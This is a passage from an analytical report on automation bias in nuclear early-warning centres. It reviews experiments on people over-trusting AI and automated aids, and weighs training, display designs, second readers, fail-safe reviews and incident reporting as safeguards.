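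Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

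Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. When they measured familiarity alone, the estimated rate rose and fell more sharply, from 19 per cent to 29 and back to 22.

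They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a short course on AI could do harm by making suspicious officers overconfident.

That is a reason to test short courses before relying on them, but the experiment doesn't show that they backfire. Nobody assigned participants to learn about AI, so those who already knew about it may differ from the rest in other ways. The index also measures little technical knowledge. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of its quiz questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflects having used AI and read about it.

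The rate of changing answers also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not an error rate. More encouragingly, a separate analysis found that among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to measure how far doctors trained in AI defer to ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They described the aim in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's advice or ignore it. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.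 These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. The 12-point gap also overstates the harm from bad advice, since the other doctors had useful help on the same three cases. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

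In some ways, doctors given a written case are a better comparison for warning officers than members of the public shown a picture of an aircraft, because doctors and warning officers are both experts who could reach a conclusion without the machine. But the doctors worked alone and had no second sensor to consult.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and gave those who took part a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The academy teaches all its cadets something about AI and about making decisions in combat.

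The cadets were more cautious about AI than the public was. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public. In the test, the cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public.

The cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public sample. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others. A ministry that certifies a warning model should expect the certificate to have a similar effect on officers, and should be sure that the model deserves it.

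To measure errors, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
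| Reported algorithm aversion, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows both count how often people followed wrong AI advice, but they divide by different totals. The first row divides by all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The second divides only by the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total, which roughly doubles the percentages. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The second row is more useful to a ministry because it estimates how often an officer will follow the AI when it is wrong. The cadets did so about one time in twelve, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

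From the third row, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that cadets and the public were about equally likely to reject correct advice. But the 45 per cent figure is a share of all rounds, and the AI was right in only about half of them. If the figure counted only rejections, people would, implausibly, have rejected about nine in ten correct answers. It seems to include everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, even if that answer was already correct. It is therefore weak evidence of how common algorithm aversion was in either group.

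The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not have caused it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived. Timing may also matter, because the public took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in 2025, when many would have seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little between the two tests, and that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on that understanding.

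A bigger problem is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Many members of the public had little reason to trust their own judgement, so taking the AI's advice was reasonable. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

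The adjusted analysis also gives little support to the idea that the cadets made fewer errors because they had learned about AI. Once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet, a higher score for AI background did not predict fewer errors. The analysis might have missed a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey, but the cadets may also have benefited from general military training, practice at recognising equipment or taking the test more seriously.

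The test also did not measure omission errors. Participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice, so they never had to notice a problem that the machine had not flagged. In a warning centre, such a problem would be an attack or a broken sensor.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other services. Nuclear warning crews would be harder to study, partly because their members work as a team and can phone the people who run the sensors.

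### Practising with a machine that fails

Two small experiments from the Berlin Institute of Technology are better evidence that training can change behaviour, because the researchers decided which kind of training each volunteer received. In both, the volunteers supervised a simulated industrial process while an automated aid diagnosed its faults.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, describes an experiment with 24 participants. During training, an automated aid gave some of them false diagnoses. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might fail, but the experience did not eliminate careless checking.

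Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested a different failure, in which the aid gave no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. The aid normally warned them of faults, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair, but they could also check the underlying readings themselves.

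The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, it missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

At the first missed fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that courses that only tell officers about a system's limitations may not prepare them well.

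By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared, at 22 per cent against 18. After one real failure, the first group had learned roughly what the other had learned in training. People can safely learn this from a failure in an air-supply simulation, but a nuclear command can't wait until its first real failure to learn it.

Practice with missed faults did not protect the students from the false diagnosis at the end. Across the two groups, 74 per cent ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between them. The students had learned not to rely on the aid when it reported no fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more closely but did not make them more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

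Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function a system performs. For a warning model, instructors would have to simulate missed attacks, false reports of attacks, wrong classifications of real rockets and unreported sensor faults. Like the designers of simulated tests, instructors can only include failures that somebody has thought of.

More checking would not prevent every error. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had checked all the readings needed to prove the aid wrong but followed it anyway. The crew of the USS Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude available and still reported that it was descending. Training therefore has to cover how to interpret conflicting evidence as well as where to find it.

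An undergraduate thesis tested the same idea in a simulated nuclear crisis. The student put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, but with the authority to launch. Participants read five scenarios in which the United States faced a possible attack by North Korea. Each scenario listed 25 warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the risk and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data.

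After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once in the first four scenarios | 9.1% |

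People who had seen the AI fail launched at about the same rate as people who had no AI. That is striking for such a simple intervention and fits the Berlin experiments. But the percentages represent only 3 of 34 people in the top row, 11 of 35 in the middle row and 4 of 44 in the bottom row.

The experiment also lacked a group that received the same assessment from a human. People might have followed a confident human analyst just as readily. If so, the problem would be trust in advisers generally. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise, and no participant's choice could start a real war.

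The earlier failure was also easy to learn from. The AI had greatly overstated the risk in a plainly safe scenario, and it made the same kind of mistake again a few minutes later. A warning officer might have to recognise a different mistake months after the exercise. The Berlin experiment did not test the effect of a long delay either, since its students trained with the aid and took the test on the same day.

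In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Manzey also helped run both Berlin experiments, which found that training reduced some forms of misplaced trust. These findings are compatible because training can make an error less common without preventing it entirely. A nuclear command therefore can't rely on training as the only safeguard between a false warning and a launch order.

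### Errors that almost never happen

The machines in all of these experiments failed far more often than any warning system that a ministry would accept.

| Setting | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|
| Aircraft identification, public and cadets | About half of the advice |
| Doctors who received flawed advice | 3 of 6 cases |
| Spacecraft simulation, test period | 3 of 14 faults |
| Nuclear crisis, AI with no earlier failure | 1 of 5 scenarios |
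| Illustrative warning model | One false attack warning in ten years |

Suppose five crews take turns on watch and an officer serves for two years. If the model in the last row gives one false attack warning every ten years, the average officer will be on duty for 0.04 false warnings (0.1 a year × 2 years ÷ 5 crews). About 96 per cent of officers would finish their service without seeing one.

People seem to become less careful when an automated aid has given a long run of correct answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Bahner and colleagues cite several other studies in which very reliable systems led people to monitor them less. Making a warning model more accurate could therefore make its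 remaining errors harder for officers to catch.

The cadets' rate of one in twelve therefore doesn't predict how often warning officers would follow a false warning. Officers who had worked with a reliable model for two years might follow its first false warning much more often than the cadets did, or less often because they would have colleagues, separate sensor data and a much stronger reason to be careful. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

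Planted errors are the obvious remedy because they show officers failures they would otherwise never see, but no place to plant them is entirely satisfactory. Putting false attacks into the live system would risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979. A separate simulator is much safer, but officers know when they are in one and may check things there that they would not check on an ordinary night shift.

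Long exercises would reduce this problem. A crew could spend whole shifts in the simulator with a model that was almost always right, without knowing whether that day's session contained an error. Instructors would record whether the officers looked at the direct sensor data, even when the model was right. This would give them a measurement from every session, whereas planted errors would be too rare to show much about any one officer.

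If every attack warning in the simulator turned out to be a machine error, officers would learn to dismiss such warnings, including a real one. Some exercises should therefore include simulated attacks that the model identifies correctly, and some should include correct warnings that look odd.

Officers can also learn that a model that has correctly reported no attack for ten years may still be unreliable when it warns of one. Its record is good evidence that it can recognise ordinary events, but very weak evidence about its attack warnings, because it has hardly given any. In the earlier example of a warning system with a single sensor, only about one alarm in 1,000 was real. An officer could reasonably trust such a system to identify a weather satellite's launch and still think its report of an attack was probably false.

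The Berlin results are some evidence that people can learn this distinction, because the students trusted one function of the aid less without losing trust in the other. Instructors would have to teach officers to check an unlikely attack warning rather than dismiss it, since a real attack would also be an unlikely event.

A trial with serving warning officers could settle more of this than another survey of the public. It would randomly assign officers to either a lecture or practice with planted errors, then test them all several months later in long simulator shifts with a single error. The students in Berlin became alert after one failure, so each officer can provide only one useful result. The trial would therefore need about 175 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 18 per cent to 8, the difference between the public and the cadets.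 One country's warning centres might struggle to spare that many, but allies could pool their staff, or a ministry could include air-defence crews, who do similar work and are more numerous.

### What a leader could practise

None of these experiments included a head of government. The thesis experiment comes closest to a leader's task because its participants read a summary and decided whether to launch, while warning officers mainly judge whether a report is true. The student suggests that real leaders might do better because they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons and would probably concentrate harder. The student also suggests that they might do worse because they would be under much greater stress, with more complicated information and perhaps years of good experience with the system.

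Leaders can't spend weeks in a simulator, so choosing what to cover matters more for them than for officers. A tour of an impressive new warning system might be worse than no training if it made a leader much more confident but only slightly better informed. An hour would probably be better spent rehearsing one realistic false alarm. Advisers would present a high-confidence AI assessment and a set of strike options, and the leader would practise asking which parts of the briefing came from AI, what the sensors outside the model had detected, and what would be lost by waiting.

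The leader should not know in advance whether the alarm in the exercise is false, for the same reason officers should not. If the doctrine requires an answer within six minutes, the rehearsal should last six minutes, so that the leader learns how many of those questions there is time to ask. Anyone who might have to take over during an attack, such as a vice-president, would need the same rehearsal, and a newly elected leader would need it before taking office.

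## Procedures and displays that make people check the machine

Training relies on officers remembering to check a model, perhaps months after their last exercise and at the end of a night shift. Procedures and displays can build the check into the task. For example, software can hide the model's assessment until the officer has entered their own.

How well these procedures and displays work depends on why people follow a faulty machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't look at readily available evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Most procedures and displays address the weak form by making people look at the evidence. They may do little for someone who has looked and still believes the machine, as some of the students in the Berlin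 experiment did.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. To prevent this, a warning officer could classify an event from the sensor data, lock in the answer, and only then see the model's classification.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of over-reliance on AI, with 19,774 participants in total. In one of them, Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Expertise gives only limited protection. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms, and the accuracy of even the most experienced group fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent when the AI was wrong.

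Judging before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues tested both orders with radiologists and cardiologists, who diagnosed better overall when they saw the AI's answer first, although its wrong answers then influenced them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their view when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. A warning centre has more reason than a hospital to worry about one rare wrong answer, but an officer who insists that an event is harmless could also dismiss a real attack. When the officer and the AI disagree, the centre should therefore call the sensor sites rather than automatically accept either answer.

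*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recommends that reviewers of civil nuclear safety cases make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but only on findings that matter for safety, because doing so every time would take too much work. Early-warning officers would also have to be selective. But if the software asked for their judgement first only when the model had detected an attack, the request itself would reveal what the model had detected. The software would therefore also have to ask about some randomly chosen routine events.

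The delay is however long the officer takes to read the data, perhaps a minute. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, giving participants longer to look before the AI's suggestion appeared made them trust their own judgement more, while hurrying them afterwards increased the AI's influence. The effects were weaker in a spatial reasoning task, so a ministry would need to test them on sensor data before using them to decide how to divide an officer's limited time.

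### Labels, confidence figures and raw data

The experiments don't show that labelling an assessment as AI-generated makes readers more careful. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice from AI as lower in quality than human advice and relied on it anyway. Klingbeil and colleagues had 319 people play a financial game and found that they relied more on advice labelled as AI, even when it contradicted other information they had.

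Labels are still worth having because they can show a leader that two agreeing reports came from the same model. To do this, a label has to name the model and stay attached when an analyst copies a figure onto a briefing slide. A leader can read it in seconds if staff have traced the sources beforehand.

Confidence figures and explanations are meant to help people notice when the model may be wrong. Stein describes a randomised study that tested explanations with clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could easily have been due to chance.

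Romeo and Conti conclude that an AI's explanations can increase misplaced trust. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, or find a complicated one too tiring to check. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps marking the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists neglected the unmarked areas. In a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, explanations that made a hard task easier to check reduced over-reliance.

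For a warning officer, the equivalent would be a display that makes it easy to compare the model's conclusion with the evidence. It might list that two satellites detected a plume, one radar detected nothing and another radar is out of service. An officer can check such a list in seconds, but has nothing to compare if the display shows only "Attack, 97 per cent".

Putting accurate data on the screen does not ensure that people check it, however. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes 80 students who monitored gauges and a map in a simulated aircraft. Half also had an automated aid, which failed to report six events. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. The correct readings were on their screen, and the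 experimenters had told them that those readings were always accurate and the aid was not.

### Checks that the user has to complete

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in one group, a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

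The three forced designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two that only explained the suggestion, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Choosing a healthier side dish is very different from assessing a missile warning, but the dislike probably carries over. Officers who find a check annoying may look for ways around it, much as sailors on the USS John S. McCain disabled their touch screen.

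A 30-second wait would use 8 per cent of a president's six minutes. Officers would also soon learn that the delay was artificial. It would be better to give them a task during that time, such as entering the number of objects each radar is tracking.

Reminders are quicker but seem much weaker. In a second NASA-funded experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants. Neither this nor telling people during training that they must verify every instruction had a detectable effect on errors. Only explaining the errors people make with automation helped. It reduced the number of false instructions that people followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

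Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 illustrates why a confirmation box can fail. Kahn and colleagues blame a poorly designed menu, but the Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the officer who sent the alert believed a drill was a real attack. When a prompt appeared asking whether he was sure, he clicked yes. The prompt could not help because he was already certain, but one that required him to look up a radar reading might have.

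Romeo and Conti think that encouraging people to verify is more promising than better explanations. Part of their evidence comes from Kupfer and colleagues, who had 93 people choose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and warning people about possible errors made them check more. This doesn't contradict the failure of Skitka's reminder, which displayed the word "Verify" but didn't necessarily get people to do it. However, careful people may both check more and decide better, so the link between checking and better decisions is weaker evidence than Buçinca and colleagues' randomized experiment.

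People can also believe they have checked when they haven't. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in a simulator tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. Telling pilots they would be held accountable did not significantly improve their performance, but pilots who felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors. A ticked box saying "I have checked the radar data" is therefore weak evidence that anyone did.

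Language models make checking harder because their output is often a fluent summary with no instrument reading to check it against. But in a trial of chest-pain triage that Stein describes, help from GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a similar model lowered doctors' scores. A good procedure would keep most of the gain in accuracy while catching the errors, so a ministry should test it with both correct and incorrect advice.

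Stein wants every AI-generated finding to link to the document or fact it depends on. An officer could then click on "radar detected no missiles" and see the readings. Links can't reveal what the model left out, such as a radar that is out of service, so a fixed display that the model does not control should show the status of every sensor.

### Who can overrule whom

Designers also have to decide what happens when a person refuses to follow the software. Kahn and colleagues explain that the two largest aircraft manufacturers settled this differently. Airbus uses hard limits, which stop a pilot from making a manoeuvre that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but allow the manoeuvre.

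Each approach has had disasters. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing introduced software to prevent stalls. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained it well, and the pilots did not respond as the company had assumed. In 2009, ice on an Airbus flown by Air France caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew received many alerts and did not recognise that the aircraft was stalling, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

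Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. They cite both companies' strong safety records, but two manufacturers and a handful of crashes are too little evidence to show which approach leads to less automation bias. The 737 MAX also shows that the right to override an automated system helps people little if they don't understand the system.

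A nuclear warning centre's software could block any AI-generated attack assessment until a person had checked it. If the sensors needed for the check had been destroyed, officers could still report an attack by voice on their own authority.

### A second reader

In theory, adding a second reader greatly reduces the chance of accepting a false AI verdict. Suppose one reader accepts a false verdict 18.2 per cent of the time, the rate for the public in the West Point comparison. Two independent readers would both accept it 0.182 × 0.182, or 3.3 per cent, of the time. At the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, both would accept it 0.7 per cent of the time.

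The second NASA-funded experiment tested whether pairs do this well. Skitka recruited 144 students, of whom 48 flew the simulator alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the system and worked through multiplication problems. Across the whole experiment, crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported that pairs and individuals were equally prone to both errors.

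If the two students had judged independently, and either could have stopped an error, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the false instructions. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a difference that large. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, and a co-pilot without arithmetic to do might have caught more errors.

One reason is that both students were looking at the same screen. Suppose 8 per cent of false verdicts look so convincing that any reader accepts them nine times in ten, and readers accept the rest only 1.2 per cent of the time. Each reader still accepts 8.3 per cent of false verdicts overall. But because the second reader mostly catches errors that are easy to catch, both accept about 6.5 per cent (0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9, plus a tiny contribution from the rest), nine times the figure for independent readers.

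Rank can have a similar effect even when the evidence is less convincing. The table assumes that a junior officer hears a superior accept the verdict before giving their own opinion.

| Second reader | Both accept, if each alone accepts 18.2% | Both accept, if each alone accepts 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Keeps quiet about half of their objections | 10.8% | 4.5% |
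| Always agrees with the superior | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Shared responsibility may also make each person check less. Stein warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked the AI's output. Rules that require a second official to approve a launch have the same weakness.

A ministry could make the two readers more independent by giving one of them the raw sensor data without the model's verdict. Both would record an answer before speaking to each other, and they would report to different commanders. If they worked at the same time, this would add little delay, but it would require more staff on every shift.

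The ministry also needs a rule for when the two readers disagree. Letting either one cancel a warning would make it easier to miss an attack, just as requiring two sensors to agree does. Passing on the warning with the disagreement stated would be safer.

### Assigned dissent and the effect of rank

A commander could also assign someone to argue that the AI is wrong. This makes objecting part of that person's job, so a junior officer doesn't have to volunteer to contradict a superior. The dissenter might help with strong automation bias by making the group discuss evidence that everyone has seen and discounted.

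Role-played dissent may be less useful than sincere dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers reported in 2001 that groups thought better when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. In a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a language model played devil's advocate, and there was some evidence that groups relied on AI more appropriately when the model argued against the AI's recommendation. Neither experiment involved military staff. In a warning centre, a language model that argued against the machine's verdict would need its own access to the sensor data, or it might produce plausible doubts about a real attack.

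Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop in which the European Leadership Network, a think tank, had military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers work through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation. The third kept these and added AI warnings about where bias might enter the decision.

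Pogrebna and Paul describe AI as a "bias modulator", meaning it could strengthen or expose a bias. Participants tended to welcome AI output that matched what they already thought and set aside output that didn't. This selective trust combines automation bias with algorithm aversion. It would also weaken the practice of judging first, because an officer who has already decided on "attack" may treat a model's agreement as proof.

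Participants said that hierarchy can silence dissent, and that authority in their own groups tended to go to whoever spoke with confidence. Some recalled meetings in which senior people dominated. But many of the workshop groups had active disagreements, so the claim about hierarchy is based more on participants' recollections than on anything the organisers measured.

The workshop provides only weak evidence that any of the measures work. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the results of each round. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice. The organisers designed the AI to provoke reflection rather than to imitate a real warning system. The workshop is more useful as a source of ideas to test, such as having junior officers speak first or revealing everyone's recorded judgements at the same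 time.

### Fitting the checks into a few minutes

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that checking an AI's output could use up all the time that the AI saves in nuclear early warning. Staff would have to verify every reported attack, however accurate the model, and trying to understand why an opaque model had reported an attack would take even longer. The paper gives no measurements, but its argument applies directly to Mineiro's hope that AI will give leaders more time.

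Whether they are right depends partly on how a centre arranges the work. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing software needs four minutes to characterise a launch and a new model needs one.

| Step | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Model analyses the data | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Officers record their own judgements | 45 seconds | While the model runs |
| First reader checks the sensor data | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
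| Second reader checks the sensor data | 45 seconds | At the same time |
| Dissenter states the case against | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 4 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

The model saves no time if staff carry out the steps one after another, but 90 seconds of the three-minute saving remain if they overlap them. A ministry should estimate a leader's extra decision time from what is left after the checks, not from the model's processing speed. It would have to measure that time in exercises, because a check that takes one minute when the sensors agree could take much longer when they don't.

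## Reviewing systems in service and reassuring other states

A ministry has to keep examining a system after approving it. Officers may take a check seriously in the system's first month but click through it by the third year. Meanwhile, the supplier updates the model, trained staff leave, and other offices connect their own tools.

The most thorough proposal for reviewing systems in service is the fail-safe review, whose leading advocate is the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They aim to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

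### How a fail-safe review works

The reviewers need security clearances but shouldn't run or buy the systems they examine, because an official who approved a warning model has a reason to find it safe. For example, in 1990 US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to look for ways that a launch could happen by accident or without authorization. It reported in 1992.

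Most of what the committee found is still secret. The clearest change in the following years concerned missile submarines, whose crews could physically launch without a code from outside. In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to fit coded control devices to the submarines by 1997, though the public record doesn't show how much the committee influenced that decision. The devices guard against unauthorised use, but would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning.

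Congress ordered another independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, nearly 30 years after the first. The government has not published the review's findings.

Reviewers can publish more than this. In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported publicly to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of nuclear warheads. They were worried about the Trident II submarine missile, which carries its warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. The government kept the design, but publication let outsiders see that officials had received the warning and chosen not to act on it. Nobody has compared accident rates with and without such reviews, so the case for them rests on the faults they might find.

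AI makes those faults harder to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, human judgement was central to decisions, and engineers could adequately test the technology. A learned model weakens all three assumptions because it may behave unexpectedly after an update, its summaries may determine which information people judge, and no practical number of tests can show that its false attack warnings are rare enough.

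The proposal would also extend reviews beyond NC3 to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. This is somewhat urgent in the United States. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes March testimony by Richard Correll, the current head of STRATCOM, that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Three months later, Scharre and Depp said nuclear integration had become a lower priority. Both statements could be true if STRATCOM mostly uses AI to sort data outside the warning and launch systems, but only someone with access could check.

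Reviewers could trace a recent briefing back to its sources, as the ministry would have done when it first sorted its AI tools. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests further questions, such as whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, who is responsible for each system, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. A useful panel would need both AI specialists and former commanders, none with a stake in the product.

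There is no agreed meaning of "periodic" review. A 30-year gap between reviews is too long for software that a supplier can change every week. One workable rule would be a full review every three years, plus a shorter one whenever a new model begins to inform warnings of an attack. The leader and cleared legislators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary stating how many recommendations the ministry had carried out. Without this reporting, the ministry could leave a serious fault unfixed after a review had found it.

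### Incident reports, surprise exercises and the power to disconnect

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants military officials to report regularly on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks, and wants independent auditors to check their practice.

The audits would depend on honest reports from the watch floor. If an officer notices that a model's summary has left out a broken radar, and no harm has resulted, the easiest course is to correct the summary without reporting the omission. Civil aviation addresses this problem by sending reports to an agency that does not regulate airlines. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, so pilots can describe a mistake without handing the evidence to the regulator.

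Nuclear crews have strong reasons not to report problems. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Investigators blamed a culture in which commanders expected perfect scores and used them to decide promotions. The case suggests that a reporting scheme would fail if an honest report could end a career.

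Reports might increase because crews have become more willing to make them, even if the system is not getting worse. The ministry should also record figures that don't depend on crews' willingness to report, such as how often the model's output disagreed with the direct sensor data and how many events the model assessed.

Unannounced exercises would show what crews do when they aren't expecting a test. One crew could take over the live watch while another went straight to a simulator with planted errors like those used in training. The staff who answer the phones at the sensor sites would take part too, so instructors could see whether a call for confirmation reached anyone who could help. The false data must have no route to real forces.

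Even a perfect score in exercises would be weak evidence that crews reliably catch errors. If they caught the error in all 20 of a year's exercises, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence. Shanahan calls exercises and simulations crucial but insufficient, because none can reproduce the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. Exercises and simulations are better at finding particular weaknesses, such as a phone number that nobody answers.

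An officer who finds a fault also needs to be able to act on it. A sensible rule would let the watch commander disconnect a model immediately and without approval, but require engineers and a senior official to agree before anyone reconnected it. This is practical only if the older software still runs and the staff remember how to use it, so some exercises should include an unexpected disconnection.

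This power helps only with faults that somebody notices, and an enemy might feed a model strange data to get it switched off just before an attack. Officers should therefore treat a sudden malfunction during a crisis as possible interference, though it could also be an ordinary fault.

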